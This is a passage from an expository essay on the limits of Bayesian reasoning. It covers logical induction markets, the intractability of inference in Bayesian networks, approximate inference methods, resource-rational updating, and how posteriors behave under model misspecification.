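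In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) prove that certain ways of becoming less incoherent, like Nora's, always improve accuracy. Staffel argues in her later book, *Unsettled Thoughts*, that at least one such change also reduces the losses a bookmaker could guarantee. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek thinks this defence needs a small change, because credences can be hard to exploit and still guide action poorly.

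The direction of the change matters, though. If Nora switched to 0.2 and 0.8, she would be coherent, but her score if A is true would be 1.28 instead of about 0.15. Nora can find the right direction by simple arithmetic, but Vera had no such method. Her nearest coherent credence was 1 if the Riemann hypothesis followed from the axioms and 0 if they refuted it, and she couldn't determine which. So the reply works well for inconsistencies that a person can detect and repair, but it gives no guidance on how confident to be of an open conjecture.

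De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that conditionalization isn't defined for people whose starting credences are incoherent. They extend the betting argument for conditionalization to assess such people's plans for updating.

### Learning that one claim implies another

Perhaps a person could treat a logical fact as a piece of evidence, as Garber did for Einstein, and conditionalize on it. Readers of nostalgebraist's criticism of Bayesianism tried this with two claims, "California will be a US state in 2100" and "the US will exist in 2100". Someone who hasn't thought about the connection might be 98% confident of each and treat them as independent:

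| | The US exists | The US doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| California is a US state | 96.04% | 1.96% |
| California isn't a US state | 1.96% | 0.04% |

This person then notices that the first claim implies the second, so they drop the top right-hand cell. Dividing the remaining figures by 0.9804 makes them add up to 100% again and gives a credence of 97.96% in the claim about California and 99.96% in the claim about the US. The weaker claim is now more probable, as coherence requires.

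But the person's doubt about the survival of the US has fallen from 2% to about 0.04%, even though all they noticed was that a US state can't exist without the US. The commenter who suggested the calculation admitted that these figures look fake, but blamed the ignorant starting point and expected further data to correct it.

Nostalgebraist answered that nobody has that starting point. To fill in the table, a person has to ask how likely it is that California will be a US state when there is no US, and they will see at once that it's impossible. Before they think about the connection, the cells are empty. Filling in the table as if the claims were independent gives a definite and mistaken credence to the implication, even though it looks neutral.

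On nostalgebraist's view, people don't carry such tables in their heads. They use rough methods to judge how plausible a claim feels when somebody raises it. One claim may feel "very likely", a second "pretty likely", and the two together also "pretty likely". If each phrase stands for one number, the second claim and the combination get the same probability, which leaves no chance that the second is true without the first. The person may not believe that. They can correct the numbers, but they know so many logical relations that they should expect to keep finding new conflicts. Nostalgebraist still finds numbers useful for single decisions. For instance, someone might work out that a plan is worthwhile only if some claim is more than 97% likely, then ask whether the claim feels that likely.

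The trouble grows with longer chains of implications. Take three claims, each with a credence of 70% and treated as independent, and suppose a person then notices that the first implies the second and the second implies the third. Only four of the eight combinations remain possible:

| Which claims are true | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 34.3% | 59.1% |
| The second and third | 14.7% | 25.3% |
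| The third only | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| None | 2.7% | 4.7% |

The third claim is false only in the last row, so credence in it rises from 70% to about 95%. With five claims in the chain, credence in the last one reaches 99%, and with ten it reaches 99.99%. Even if ten claims start at 50% each, credence in the last rises to 91%, and credence in the first falls to 9%. People can often think of more claims to put in the middle of a chain, so they could become nearly certain of its last claim without learning anything about the world.

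The commenter replied that this happens because somebody has selected the implications. Suppose an opponent tosses a coin ten times and shows you only the heads. If you assume the results didn't affect which tosses you were shown, you will conclude that the coin favours heads. The Bayesian remedy is to give some credence, from the start, to the hypothesis that your opponent is selecting the evidence. Similarly, a person who sees only claims that lie between A and Z should allow for the possibility that someone chose them, and that claims elsewhere would have moved the credences back.

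Nostalgebraist worried mainly that, even without an opponent choosing the order of logical facts, a person will sometimes come across several in a row that all push a credence the same way, and so may swing between extremes. One known remedy makes the order irrelevant by treating logical facts as samples from a fixed distribution. Learning "B or not-A" then doesn't rule out any of the ways A could have been true. But mathematicians often reason by ruling things out. Many doubt that P = NP (the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) partly because so many ways it could have been true have failed.

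The commenter is right that a richer model could avoid the absurd results. But to build one, a person needs credences about how they came to notice one implication and not another, and they have to guess those too. So a person can conditionalize on logical facts, but the results are only as reliable as the starting credences, which nobody has a principled way to choose.

### A market in theorems

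Garrabrant and colleagues took a different approach, which they call logical induction, and treated credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75. Each day a slow process of deduction adds theorems to a public list, and the market sets new prices for all sentences. Traders can buy or sell shares at those prices.

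Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader has risked only $5 by then. Every later share brings a sure profit of 50 cents, so the total profit can grow without limit.

In general, let T₁, …, Tₙ be a trader's trades up to day n, counting the money spent. Let W be any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that fits the theorems listed by day n and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". Then W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is what the trader's holdings would be worth if W were correct. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all n and W, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

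A trader can profit even from sentences that no one will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B can be proved. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This criterion is weaker than the ordinary Dutch book requirement, which counts a loss against Vera even if finding the winning bets would take a proof that nobody has. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, notes that this definition of efficiency isn't crucial.

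Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion if the traders are restricted in one more way. The restriction is needed because some sentences are about their own prices, such as "My price is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it. Otherwise it is false and they should sell it. If they switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Their program combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and each day looks for prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain.

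### What the market guarantees

The price of each sentence eventually settles. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents each time. The final prices also satisfy the axioms of probability. Every theorem ends at $1 and every sentence that can be disproved ends at $0, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting from it day after day. So a reasoner who met the criterion would become logically omniscient about theorems, but only after an infinite time.

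A simpler method could achieve that much, by giving every sentence a probability of zero and changing it to 1 when a proof is found. Logical induction can also raise a theorem's price close to $1 before there is a proof. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers all inputs. The only way to prove this for a particular input may be to run the program, which takes longer as the inputs grow. Let the nth sentence be the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 when given the number n. As n grows, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, even if the proof won't be found for thousands of years. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down.

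Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with his colleague Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. After Hardy had checked enough of them, he could trust new ones that he couldn't prove. When no efficient method can find a pattern, the prices come to match the frequencies. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n.

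All of these guarantees concern what happens eventually, and none applies to a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market that meets the criterion still meets it after someone changes its prices on finitely many days. The price of the Riemann hypothesis could therefore be one cent for the first million days, even with the proof already on the list. So the criterion can't establish that Vera's 95% was more reasonable in 2025 than 1% would have been. The argument that evidence eventually overwhelms the prior had the same weakness.

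Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, its probabilities may converge very slowly, and it can't choose which questions to spend more computation on. It also can't become certain of every true generalization about numbers as it confirms more and more instances. A better program couldn't fix this last problem, because no computable method can do that and also be coherent in the limit.

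Within these limits the result is impressive. Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen features of good reasoning about logic from earlier writers, and designed their method to have just two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation. Ten others followed from those two. This gives Bayesians some support, because it shows that a version of the betting argument can apply to reasoners who aren't omniscient. But it also raises a difficulty for the exclusivity thesis, because prices that meet the criterion can break the axioms of probability on any given day, and the program doesn't set them by conditionalizing on each new theorem. Nostalgebraist doubts that logical induction solves the problem of relating many claims to one another, but argues that the existence of this research shows the problem is real.

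### Traders as scientific theories

In 2026 Ngo proposed using the same kind of market as a model of science. He had argued that credences don't suit theories that are only partly true. In the market, sentences have credences, but traders have wealth instead. Ngo suggested that traders are something like models of the world, and their wealth something like a degree of truth.

He thinks traders resemble scientific theories more closely than Bayesian hypotheses do. A new trader can join at any time, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis must be included from the start. Traders can also specialize, while a Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to every possible observation. Scientific theories are specialized too. As one reader pointed out, the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium. And several traders can do well together, since they aren't competing to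 be the one true hypothesis.

Ngo saw that the comparison between traders and scientific theories was incomplete. Traders earn nothing by explaining data that everyone already has, so general relativity would have earned nothing by explaining Mercury's orbit. Some traders get rich without any view of the world, just by noticing that "A or B" costs less than A. When scientists correct one mistake in a theory, the new version keeps most of the old one's credibility, but a new trader inherits no wealth from an old one. Unlike truth, wealth also has to be shared. If a good theory's money were divided among a hundred slightly different versions of it, each would be about as true as the original but have much less money.

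Another reader objected that wealth has no such meaning in the program that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed. The program gives each trader a budget that limits its losses, but the sizes of the budgets are arbitrary, and the proof works with any of them. The program also calculates every trader's orders each day and never discards a trader for being poor. The reader preferred a different design, in which hypotheses bid against one another to guide decisions and drop out when they run out of money.

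This objection is convincing against the original program. Ngo could still hold that theories may be partial, arrive late and succeed at the same time, but to treat wealth as a degree of truth he would need to justify his choice of budgets for the traders. Bayesians have much the same problem when they choose a prior.

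## The computational cost of Bayesian updating

Anyone who isn't logically omniscient has to calculate posteriors, which can take an enormous amount of time even when the hypotheses and priors are settled. Suppose a doctor keeps track of 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient, such as whether he smokes and whether he has a cough. By Davis's count, a model with no further assumptions needs 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, separate credences, one for every combination of these facts except the last. If the doctor learns that the patient has a cough, she has to drop half of the combinations and rescale the other 537 million or so.

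### Bayesian networks

The doctor needs far fewer numbers if most of the facts affect each other only indirectly. Smoking may cause bronchitis, and bronchitis may cause a cough. If smoking affects coughing in no other way, then once she knows whether the patient has bronchitis, learning whether he smokes doesn't change the probability she gives to a cough. A Bayesian network, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in the 1980s, is a diagram of such assumptions. Each proposition has arrows coming from its parents, the propositions it directly depends on, and the arrows never form a loop. Each proposition also has a table of its probabilities given its parents, and the probability of any full combination is the product of one entry from each table. If no proposition has more than three parents, each table needs at most eight numbers, so the doctor needs at most 240 in all.

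The network makes her credences easy to store, but calculating with them can still be hard. The obvious way to find the probability of bronchitis given a cough is to add up the products for all 268 million combinations of the other 28 facts. Sometimes she can group the terms and avoid most of the work. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that the problem is NP-hard, so no shortcut is likely to work for every network. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, where "fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

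The proof turns satisfiability problems into Bayesian networks. A satisfiability problem is to determine whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of which propositions are true and which are false. In *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout uses a formula that amounts to "neither A nor B, and not C". In the network, A, B and C are independent, and each has a probability of 50%. The network also has a proposition for each step of the formula, starting with "A or B", and the probability tables for these propositions contain only zeros and ones. The last proposition is the whole formula, which is true in one of the eight possible cases, so its probability is 1/8. In general, the probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of basic propositions. Anyone who could quickly tell whether such a probability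 is above zero could therefore quickly solve any satisfiability problem, which computer scientists think is impossible.

Working out an exact probability is harder still, because it requires counting the solutions, which can be hard even when it is trivial to see that one exists. The formula "(A or B) and (B or C)" contains no "not", so making everything true solves it, but finding its probability, 5/8, takes a count. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting solutions is intractable even for formulas without "not" and with very short clauses.

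### Why rough answers can be hard too

The doctor may not need an exact answer. If she always says 50%, she will never be wrong by more than 50 percentage points. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that guaranteeing an error of less than 50 points for every network and every piece of evidence is also NP-hard.

To see why, suppose a fast method always came within 49 percentage points of the true probability. We could turn a puzzle into a network, take the truth of the whole formula as the evidence, and use the method to estimate the probability of A. If the estimate is 50% or more, the true probability is above zero, so some solution makes A true. If it is less than 50%, the true probability is below 100%, so some solution makes A false. We fix A accordingly, then do the same for B and each remaining proposition. After one estimate per proposition, the values we have fixed must solve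 the puzzle if it has a solution, and checking whether they do is easy. Allowing the method to use random numbers and occasionally fail probably wouldn't help, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

All these results are about the worst case. They show that no fast method handles every network (unless P = NP), but many networks are easy. Suppose each of the 30 propositions depends only on the one before. We can then calculate the probability of the second from that of the first, the third from the second, and so on, reaching the last after 58 multiplications.

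The difficulty of the calculation depends on the network's treewidth, roughly a measure of how many propositions have to be considered together. It is 1 for a chain and grows as the connections become more tangled. For yes-or-no propositions, the time needed grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the size of the network. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, proved that a general method can be fast only when the treewidth is low, if a standard conjecture about satisfiability is true. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, give reasons to think that methods that don't use randomness also need memory that grows exponentially with the treewidth.

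Approximation can also be feasible when the tables contain no extreme probabilities, whereas the networks built from puzzles are full of zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that a sampling method is fast and accurate if there are only a few pieces of evidence and the entries for each proposition don't differ too much from one row of its table to another. Huggins concludes that inference is hard because of near-certain connections.

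### Posteriors that no program can calculate

Some posteriors cannot be computed even with unlimited time. In *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) constructed a pair of quantities that a program can easily simulate together, although no program can calculate the probabilities of one given the exact value of the other. Such a program would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

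The difficulty arises with continuous quantities, where any exact value usually has a probability of zero, so the ordinary formula for conditional credence doesn't apply. A simpler example of theirs shows what can go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine picks a fraction such as 3/7 or a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, which will almost certainly not be a fraction. The machine then prints the number's decimal digits one by one. The complete number determines how the coin landed, but any finite string of digits could begin either kind of number. A program has to answer after reading finitely many digits, so it can never give the right posterior.

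This rules out a universal program for Bayesian inference, but it has little effect on the doctor. Ackerman and colleagues also proved that conditional probabilities are computable when the quantities take separate values, like "positive" and "negative", or when a measurement contains well-behaved random error, as most real measurements do.

### Sampling

Monte Carlo methods estimate a posterior by simulation. In the simplest version, the doctor simulates 10,000 patients. She makes each patient ill with a probability of 1%, then draws a test result using the probability of a positive test given whether that patient is ill. She discards everyone who tests negative. About 981 patients remain, and the share who are ill estimates the posterior of 9.2%, typically to within one percentage point. Halving the typical error takes four times as many simulated patients.

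The less probable the evidence, the more simulations she needs. If she has observed thirty independent symptoms, each with a probability of one half, only about one simulated patient in a billion will match. Predicting takes fewer simulations than learning from evidence, because with no evidence to match she can keep every simulated patient, and the number she needs depends only on the accuracy she wants.

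Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids throwing samples away by moving only among the possibilities that fit the evidence. After a positive test, the doctor's original table gives "disease" a weight of 0.0090 and "no disease" a weight of 0.0891. At each step, the method proposes a move to the other possibility. It always accepts a move to a higher weight, and it accepts a move to a lower one with a probability equal to the ratio of the weights, here about 10%. In the long run, it spends 9.2% of its steps at "disease". The overall probability of the evidence, usually the hardest part to compute, cancels out of the ratio, so it doesn't have to be calculated. With 30 facts, each step can change one fact, and only the few tables that mention that fact affect the ratio.

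The shares are guaranteed to approach the posterior eventually, provided the moves can reach every possibility, but there is no general limit on how long this takes. Suppose two very different diagnoses explain the symptoms equally well, but every route between them, changing one fact at a time, passes through combinations a million times less probable. The method will typically stay with the first diagnosis for a million steps or more, and someone who stopped it earlier might be sure of a diagnosis that has a probability of only 50%. The textbook chapter *Approximate Bayesian methods* adds that these algorithms fail when nobody can write down a formula for the likelihood, and can be too slow for very large datasets.

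### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the simulation with a search. We choose a family of distributions that are easy to work with, such as those that treat every proposition as independent of the others, and look for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a candidate q and the posterior p, it is the sum over all hypotheses h of

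q(h) × log[q(h) / p(h)].

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. We don't know p, but we know the prior times the likelihood, which is p multiplied by the probability of the evidence. Using this in place of p changes the sum by the same amount for every candidate, so the same candidate is still best.

The closest member of the family can still be a poor approximation. A man sees a wet lawn and knows that either rain or the sprinkler caused it, but not both. He considers them equally probable. If he approximates these beliefs with a distribution that treats rain and the sprinkler as independent, any candidate that leaves him unsure about either cause gives some probability to "both" or "neither". The posterior gives these zero probability, so the divergence is infinite. The best candidates are therefore certainty that it was only rain and certainty that it was only the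 sprinkler. Either one makes him certain of something that has a probability of only 50%.

The method is usually much faster than sampling, but running it longer doesn't bring it any closer to the true posterior than the best member of the family. According to the slides *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference*, it succeeds only if the family contains a good approximation and the search picks it. The family of distributions the man uses doesn't contain one.

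### Does approximation solve the problem?

Psychologists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner often admit that exact inference would take too long, and say that people approximate it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, reply that approximating is often just as hard. One task in these models is to find the most probable combination of hypotheses given some observations. Finding a combination nearly as probable as the best one is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, no matter how low.

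This may surprise modellers, whose algorithms often run quickly and work well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the algorithms succeed on inputs that happen to be easy. They recommend stating which restriction makes a task easy, such as low treewidth, and checking that it is realistic. Under such a restriction, even exact inference may be feasible. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* similarly concludes that several popular ways of relaxing the demand for an exact answer do not make the general problem any easier.

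Yudkowsky claims that an approximation works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why a particular approximation comes close on some problems and not on others. That depends on the structure of the problems, so someone choosing a method needs to understand that structure as well as Bayes' theorem.

### The Bayesian answer as a standard

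These results are compatible with the view that Bayesian updating is a law and not a tool. On this view, the law holds even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe, just as the Carnot limit holds even though no real engine reaches it. *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* adds that such an ideal can be useful. For example, a walker who follows the left-hand wall through a maze but knows that a shorter path exists might think of writing a phone app that maps the maze and counts steps. The app is an improvement because it leads to shorter paths, which we can measure without knowing how the app works.

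One of the comments on Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* describes a case in which the Bayesian ideal did help. A programmer at a large company was reading the code of a spelling checker and realized that it combined a prior with evidence. Two exponents in the formula had different values, which Bayes' theorem does not justify. The programmer found that colleagues had fitted the exponents partly to the data they later used for testing. After this was corrected, the checker worked considerably better and the two exponents were equal, though still not 1, the value the theorem requires. Any statistician would have objected to the faulty test, but the programmer looked for it because the formula did not match Bayes' theorem.

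The maze comparison has a weakness, however. We can measure the length of a walker's path without knowing the shortest path, and we can likewise compare two weather forecasters by their Brier scores without knowing what an ideal Bayesian would have forecast. We are then ranking them by accuracy, and the Bayesian answer matters because it does well by that standard. This is a good reason to admire Bayesian updating, but it doesn't support the exclusivity thesis, which holds that other methods are good *because* they approximate Bayesian updating.

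### Ngo's objection to the ideal

Ngo doubts that ideal Bayesian reasoning is the same kind of thing as human reasoning. His example is a version of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that only looks up its responses in a huge table. In Ngo's version, the table lists the best action for everything that could happen in the next million years. The machine would behave like a perfect reasoner, but studying it would teach us very little about reasoning, because it doesn't do any. Ngo thinks an ideal Bayesian is similar. To be sure of including the truth, it would have to list every possible computer program. To update, it would have to work out how each of the corresponding universes develops up to the latest observation, which isn't how people think, even on a small scale.

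His dialogue gives a more practical argument, that imitating an ideal Bayesian in one respect can make a person's beliefs worse. An ideal Bayesian gains nothing by making predictions before seeing the data, since it can calculate afterwards exactly how probable each hypothesis made the data. Alice proposes to stop making predictions so that she will be more like the ideal, but Bob tells her that people need predictions to guard against explaining everything in hindsight.

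Defenders can answer that Bob's advice still aims at the ideal, because predicting in advance helps people give evidence its proper weight. That seems right, so Ngo hasn't shown that the ideal is the wrong target. But he has shown that people who reason more like an ideal Bayesian don't always reach more accurate conclusions.

### When thinking has a price

Yudkowsky notes that a person with a bicycle may have an easier trip riding around the outside of a maze than walking the shortest path through it. Similarly, accuracy isn't all that matters to a thinker, but the law about updating compares only the accuracy of credences, not the computation needed to work them out.

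The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people with limited time and knowledge often do better to "satisfice", which means searching only until they find a good enough option. Someone selling a house, for example, may accept the first offer above a certain price without estimating the probability of a better one. Simon later distinguished between the rationality of a choice and the rationality of the procedure that leads to it. A procedure can be sensible even if more thought would sometimes have led to a better choice.

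A feasible method may have to depart far from Bayesian updating. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers someone who knows exactly how a process generates its signals but has to calculate how probable a given signal is in each state of the world. For example, an investor may understand a firm's accounting without having a table of likelihoods. Liu proves that if no single action is best in every state, then under a standard assumption no fast method always picks the best action, even when there are only two possible signals.

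Accepting a slightly worse choice doesn't avoid this difficulty. Suppose treating a patient is worth 10 if he is ill and 6 if he is healthy, while not treating him is worth 2 if he is ill and 10 if he is healthy. A doctor who ignores the evidence and treats everyone is guaranteed at least 60% of the best expected payoff after every signal. Liu proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method without randomness can guarantee more for every process that might generate the signals. If the doctor still ignores the evidence but treats two patients in three at random, her guarantee rises to about 73% on average, and there is a similar barrier to improving on that.

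The result is again about the worst case, and Liu stresses that particular processes may be easy to interpret. It also depends on requiring the doctor to do well after *every* signal. If she only has to do well on average, and the number of possible signals is limited, she can simulate the process many times for each state and use the signal frequencies as likelihoods. With high probability, her average payoff will then be close to the best possible.

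Both sides can claim some support from this. Liu measures every method against the payoff of a perfect Bayesian, as defenders of the law would. But a doctor who ignores the evidence isn't doing anything like Bayesian updating, and ignoring it is an advantage when she needs a guarantee.

### Resource rationality

Bayesians can respond by including the cost of thinking in the decision. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose to explain human thought as the best use of limited computational resources. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, apply the idea to belief. They suppose that a person wants credences close to the Bayesian posterior, but that moving away from the prior is costly. If we measure both distances by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ is the price of moving one unit, the person should minimize

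(divergence from the posterior) + λ × (divergence from the prior).

The solution is to multiply the prior by the likelihood raised to the power 1/(1 + λ), and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. If λ is zero, this is conditionalization. If λ is 1, the power is one half, so the doctor's likelihood ratio of 10 shrinks to its square root, about 3.2. After a positive test, she would be 3.1% confident that the patient has the disease, instead of 9.2% under conditionalization.

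People do seem to underreact in this way. In a common type of experiment, someone draws chips from one of two bags, one mostly red and the other mostly blue, and participants say how confident they are about which bag it is. Combining earlier studies, Zhu and colleagues estimate that people raise the likelihood to the power 0.47. If 70% of the chips in one bag are red and 30% in the other, a single red chip should raise a person's confidence that the bag is the mostly red one from 50% to 70%, but with this exponent it would rise only to about 60%. The theory also implies that people should give the prior its full weight, which means an exponent of 1, but the estimate is 0.90. *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025), a later article by Zhu and Griffiths, develops the theory and connects it with several models of how people might carry out approximate inference.

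This is promising as a description of people but less convincing as a standard of rationality, because the cost doesn't measure how much calculation anyone does. A long, difficult calculation that left a person's credences unchanged would cost nothing by this measure. The rule also doesn't save the doctor any work, since she has to find the likelihoods before she can weaken them. The assumed cost also largely determines what counts as rational. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* finds that people should, on average, overestimate small probabilities under one kind of cost and underestimate them under another. Without independent evidence about the cost, a theorist could excuse either mistake as rational.

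It is also disputed whether a person who reasons this way is approximating Bayesian rationality. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, thinks it is a mistake to describe the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality, on a reasonable understanding of approximation.

### Deciding how long to think

A person who wants to account for the time and effort that thinking takes also has to decide how much thinking to do. In models by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, people choose an algorithm by weighing how much it improves their decisions against how much computation it requires. But choosing well also takes thought. A doctor with ten minutes to act could use one of them to estimate whether another five minutes of calculation would be worthwhile. Before that, she could consider whether the estimate is worth a minute, and so on without end.

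Calculating expected value can't end this regress by itself, because each calculation takes time. The doctor's credences can't end it either if they have to be coherent, because coherence requires logical omniscience, and a logically omniscient person would see no value in calculating.

In practice, people stop the regress with a habit, such as checking the two most likely diagnoses and then acting. A theorist with plenty of time can work out which habits give good results when time is short. The doctor can't do that during an emergency, but she can trust a habit because it has served her and her colleagues well in similar cases. She may have no idea how closely it resembles conditionalization.

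## What happens when every hypothesis considered is false

Even a doctor with unlimited time to calculate exact posteriors could go badly wrong if none of the hypotheses she considered was true. Statisticians usually have no true hypothesis among those they consider. George Box wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong, and Gelman and Shalizi (2010) say in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that social scientists generally agree that their own models are wrong. Gelman and Shalizi add that an analyst with enough data could reject any model now in use.

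A statistical model is a set of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible set of data. The model is misspecified if none of them is true. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) points out that misspecification is usually worse than a poor prior. In a model with a fixed number of unknown quantities, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally don't fix misspecification.

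### The closest false hypothesis

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which variational inference uses to compare an approximation with the exact posterior, can also measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth. Let g(x) be the true probability of an outcome x, and p(x) the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The divergence is the sum over all outcomes of

g(x) × log[g(x) / p(x)].

It is large if the hypothesis gives a tiny probability to something that often happens.

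Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time, and someone considers only two hypotheses, a 40% chance of heads and a 60% chance. With natural logarithms, the first has a divergence of 0.046 from the truth and the second 0.005. Each toss adds the difference, 0.041, on average to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 60%. By the law of large numbers, the total added after *n* tosses will be close to 0.041 × *n*, so the odds grow exponentially and will typically be enormous after 1,000 tosses.

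Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed in general that, under certain technical conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar theorem for models with infinitely many unknown quantities, with conditions on the prior and on the size of the model. So even when every hypothesis is false, Bayesian updating under these conditions leads to the best available approximation, as measured by this divergence.

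### Two equally wrong hypotheses

Now suppose that the coin is fair, and that Clara starts with equal credence in the same two hypotheses, 40% and 60%. Each head multiplies her odds on 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so her odds depend only on the excess of heads over tails. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the excess has a standard deviation of 100, so a result like 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails is ordinary. But it gives Clara odds of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, in favour of 60%. About a third of the time, she ends up with odds at least this extreme for one hypothesis or the other, although the two are equally far from the truth.

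The evidence has also made her forecasts worse. Before the first toss she averaged her two hypotheses and gave heads a probability of 50%, which was correct. Now she gives it 60%, and her expected Brier penalty on each toss has risen from 0.25 to 0.26. If she keeps tossing, the excess of heads will keep returning to zero and changing sign, so she will never stop swinging between near certainty of one hypothesis and near certainty of the other. Berk's theorem allows this when several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges.

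*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses a similar example, with hypotheses of 20% and 80%, to show that misspecification slows learning even when one hypothesis is closer to the truth. If the true chance of heads is 60%, there is still about a 10% chance after 50 tosses that the data favour the 20% hypothesis. If the true chance were 80%, so that the model was correct, the probability would be about 2 in 100,000. Unlike exact ties, near ties between wrong models are not rare in practice, and they may be one reason why Bayesian comparisons of evolutionary trees sometimes give a single tree a spuriously high probability.

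### Intervals that are too narrow

Misspecification can also produce a good estimate with too much confidence. The Poisson model, a standard choice for counts of events, assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Suppose a hospital averages 25 emergency admissions a day. The model then implies a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. But icy roads bring in many patients on the same day, so the real variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10.

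If one day's admissions don't affect the next day's, the average number of admissions after 100 days has a typical error of 1. A Bayesian who uses the Poisson model with a fairly flat prior will calculate a typical error of only 0.5 and a 95% interval that extends 0.98 on either side of the average. That interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time. After 10,000 days, the interval will be ten times narrower, but the percentage will be the same.

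The posterior is centred in the right place here, because the Poisson distribution closest to the truth has the correct mean. Jewson explains that, under the usual conditions, the posterior becomes a bell curve around the closest hypothesis, but its width depends on how much the data vary according to the model, not on how much they really vary.

A strong Bayesian may object that 95% is a credence, not a promise about how often such intervals are right. *On the Uncertainty of the Bayesian Estimator*, a 2016 dialogue on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, answers this well. Brain-imaging researchers estimate the responses of tens of thousands of small regions at once, and they would not be happy if their 99% intervals were right for 1% of the regions. The dialogue makes this point even about correct models, since a Bayesian's 95% intervals are guaranteed to be right 95% of the time only on average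 over the prior. Misspecification removes even that guarantee. If a health ministry used the Poisson model to estimate admissions at 1,000 hospitals, it should expect its 95% intervals to be wrong for about 330 of them instead of 50, and it would be using those intervals to plan beds.

### Bayesian averaging that overfits

Grünwald and van Ommen found a more surprising failure in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. They generated artificial data in two ways. In the first, each outcome was one tenth of the sum of four predictors, plus bell-shaped noise with a variance of 1/40. A Bayesian program could use up to 50 predictors. It started with a prior over how many were needed, then averaged the predictions of all the models, weighting each model by its posterior probability.

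In the second, they tossed a coin for each data point. If it landed heads, they made the point "easy" by setting every predictor and the outcome to zero. If it landed tails, they used the same equation as before but doubled the variance of the noise. The average variance stayed the same, but the program's assumption that the noise is the same everywhere was now false. The easy points lie exactly on the line that the program is supposed to find, so they look harmless. The model with the four correct predictors is still the closest to the truth and still makes the best predictions.

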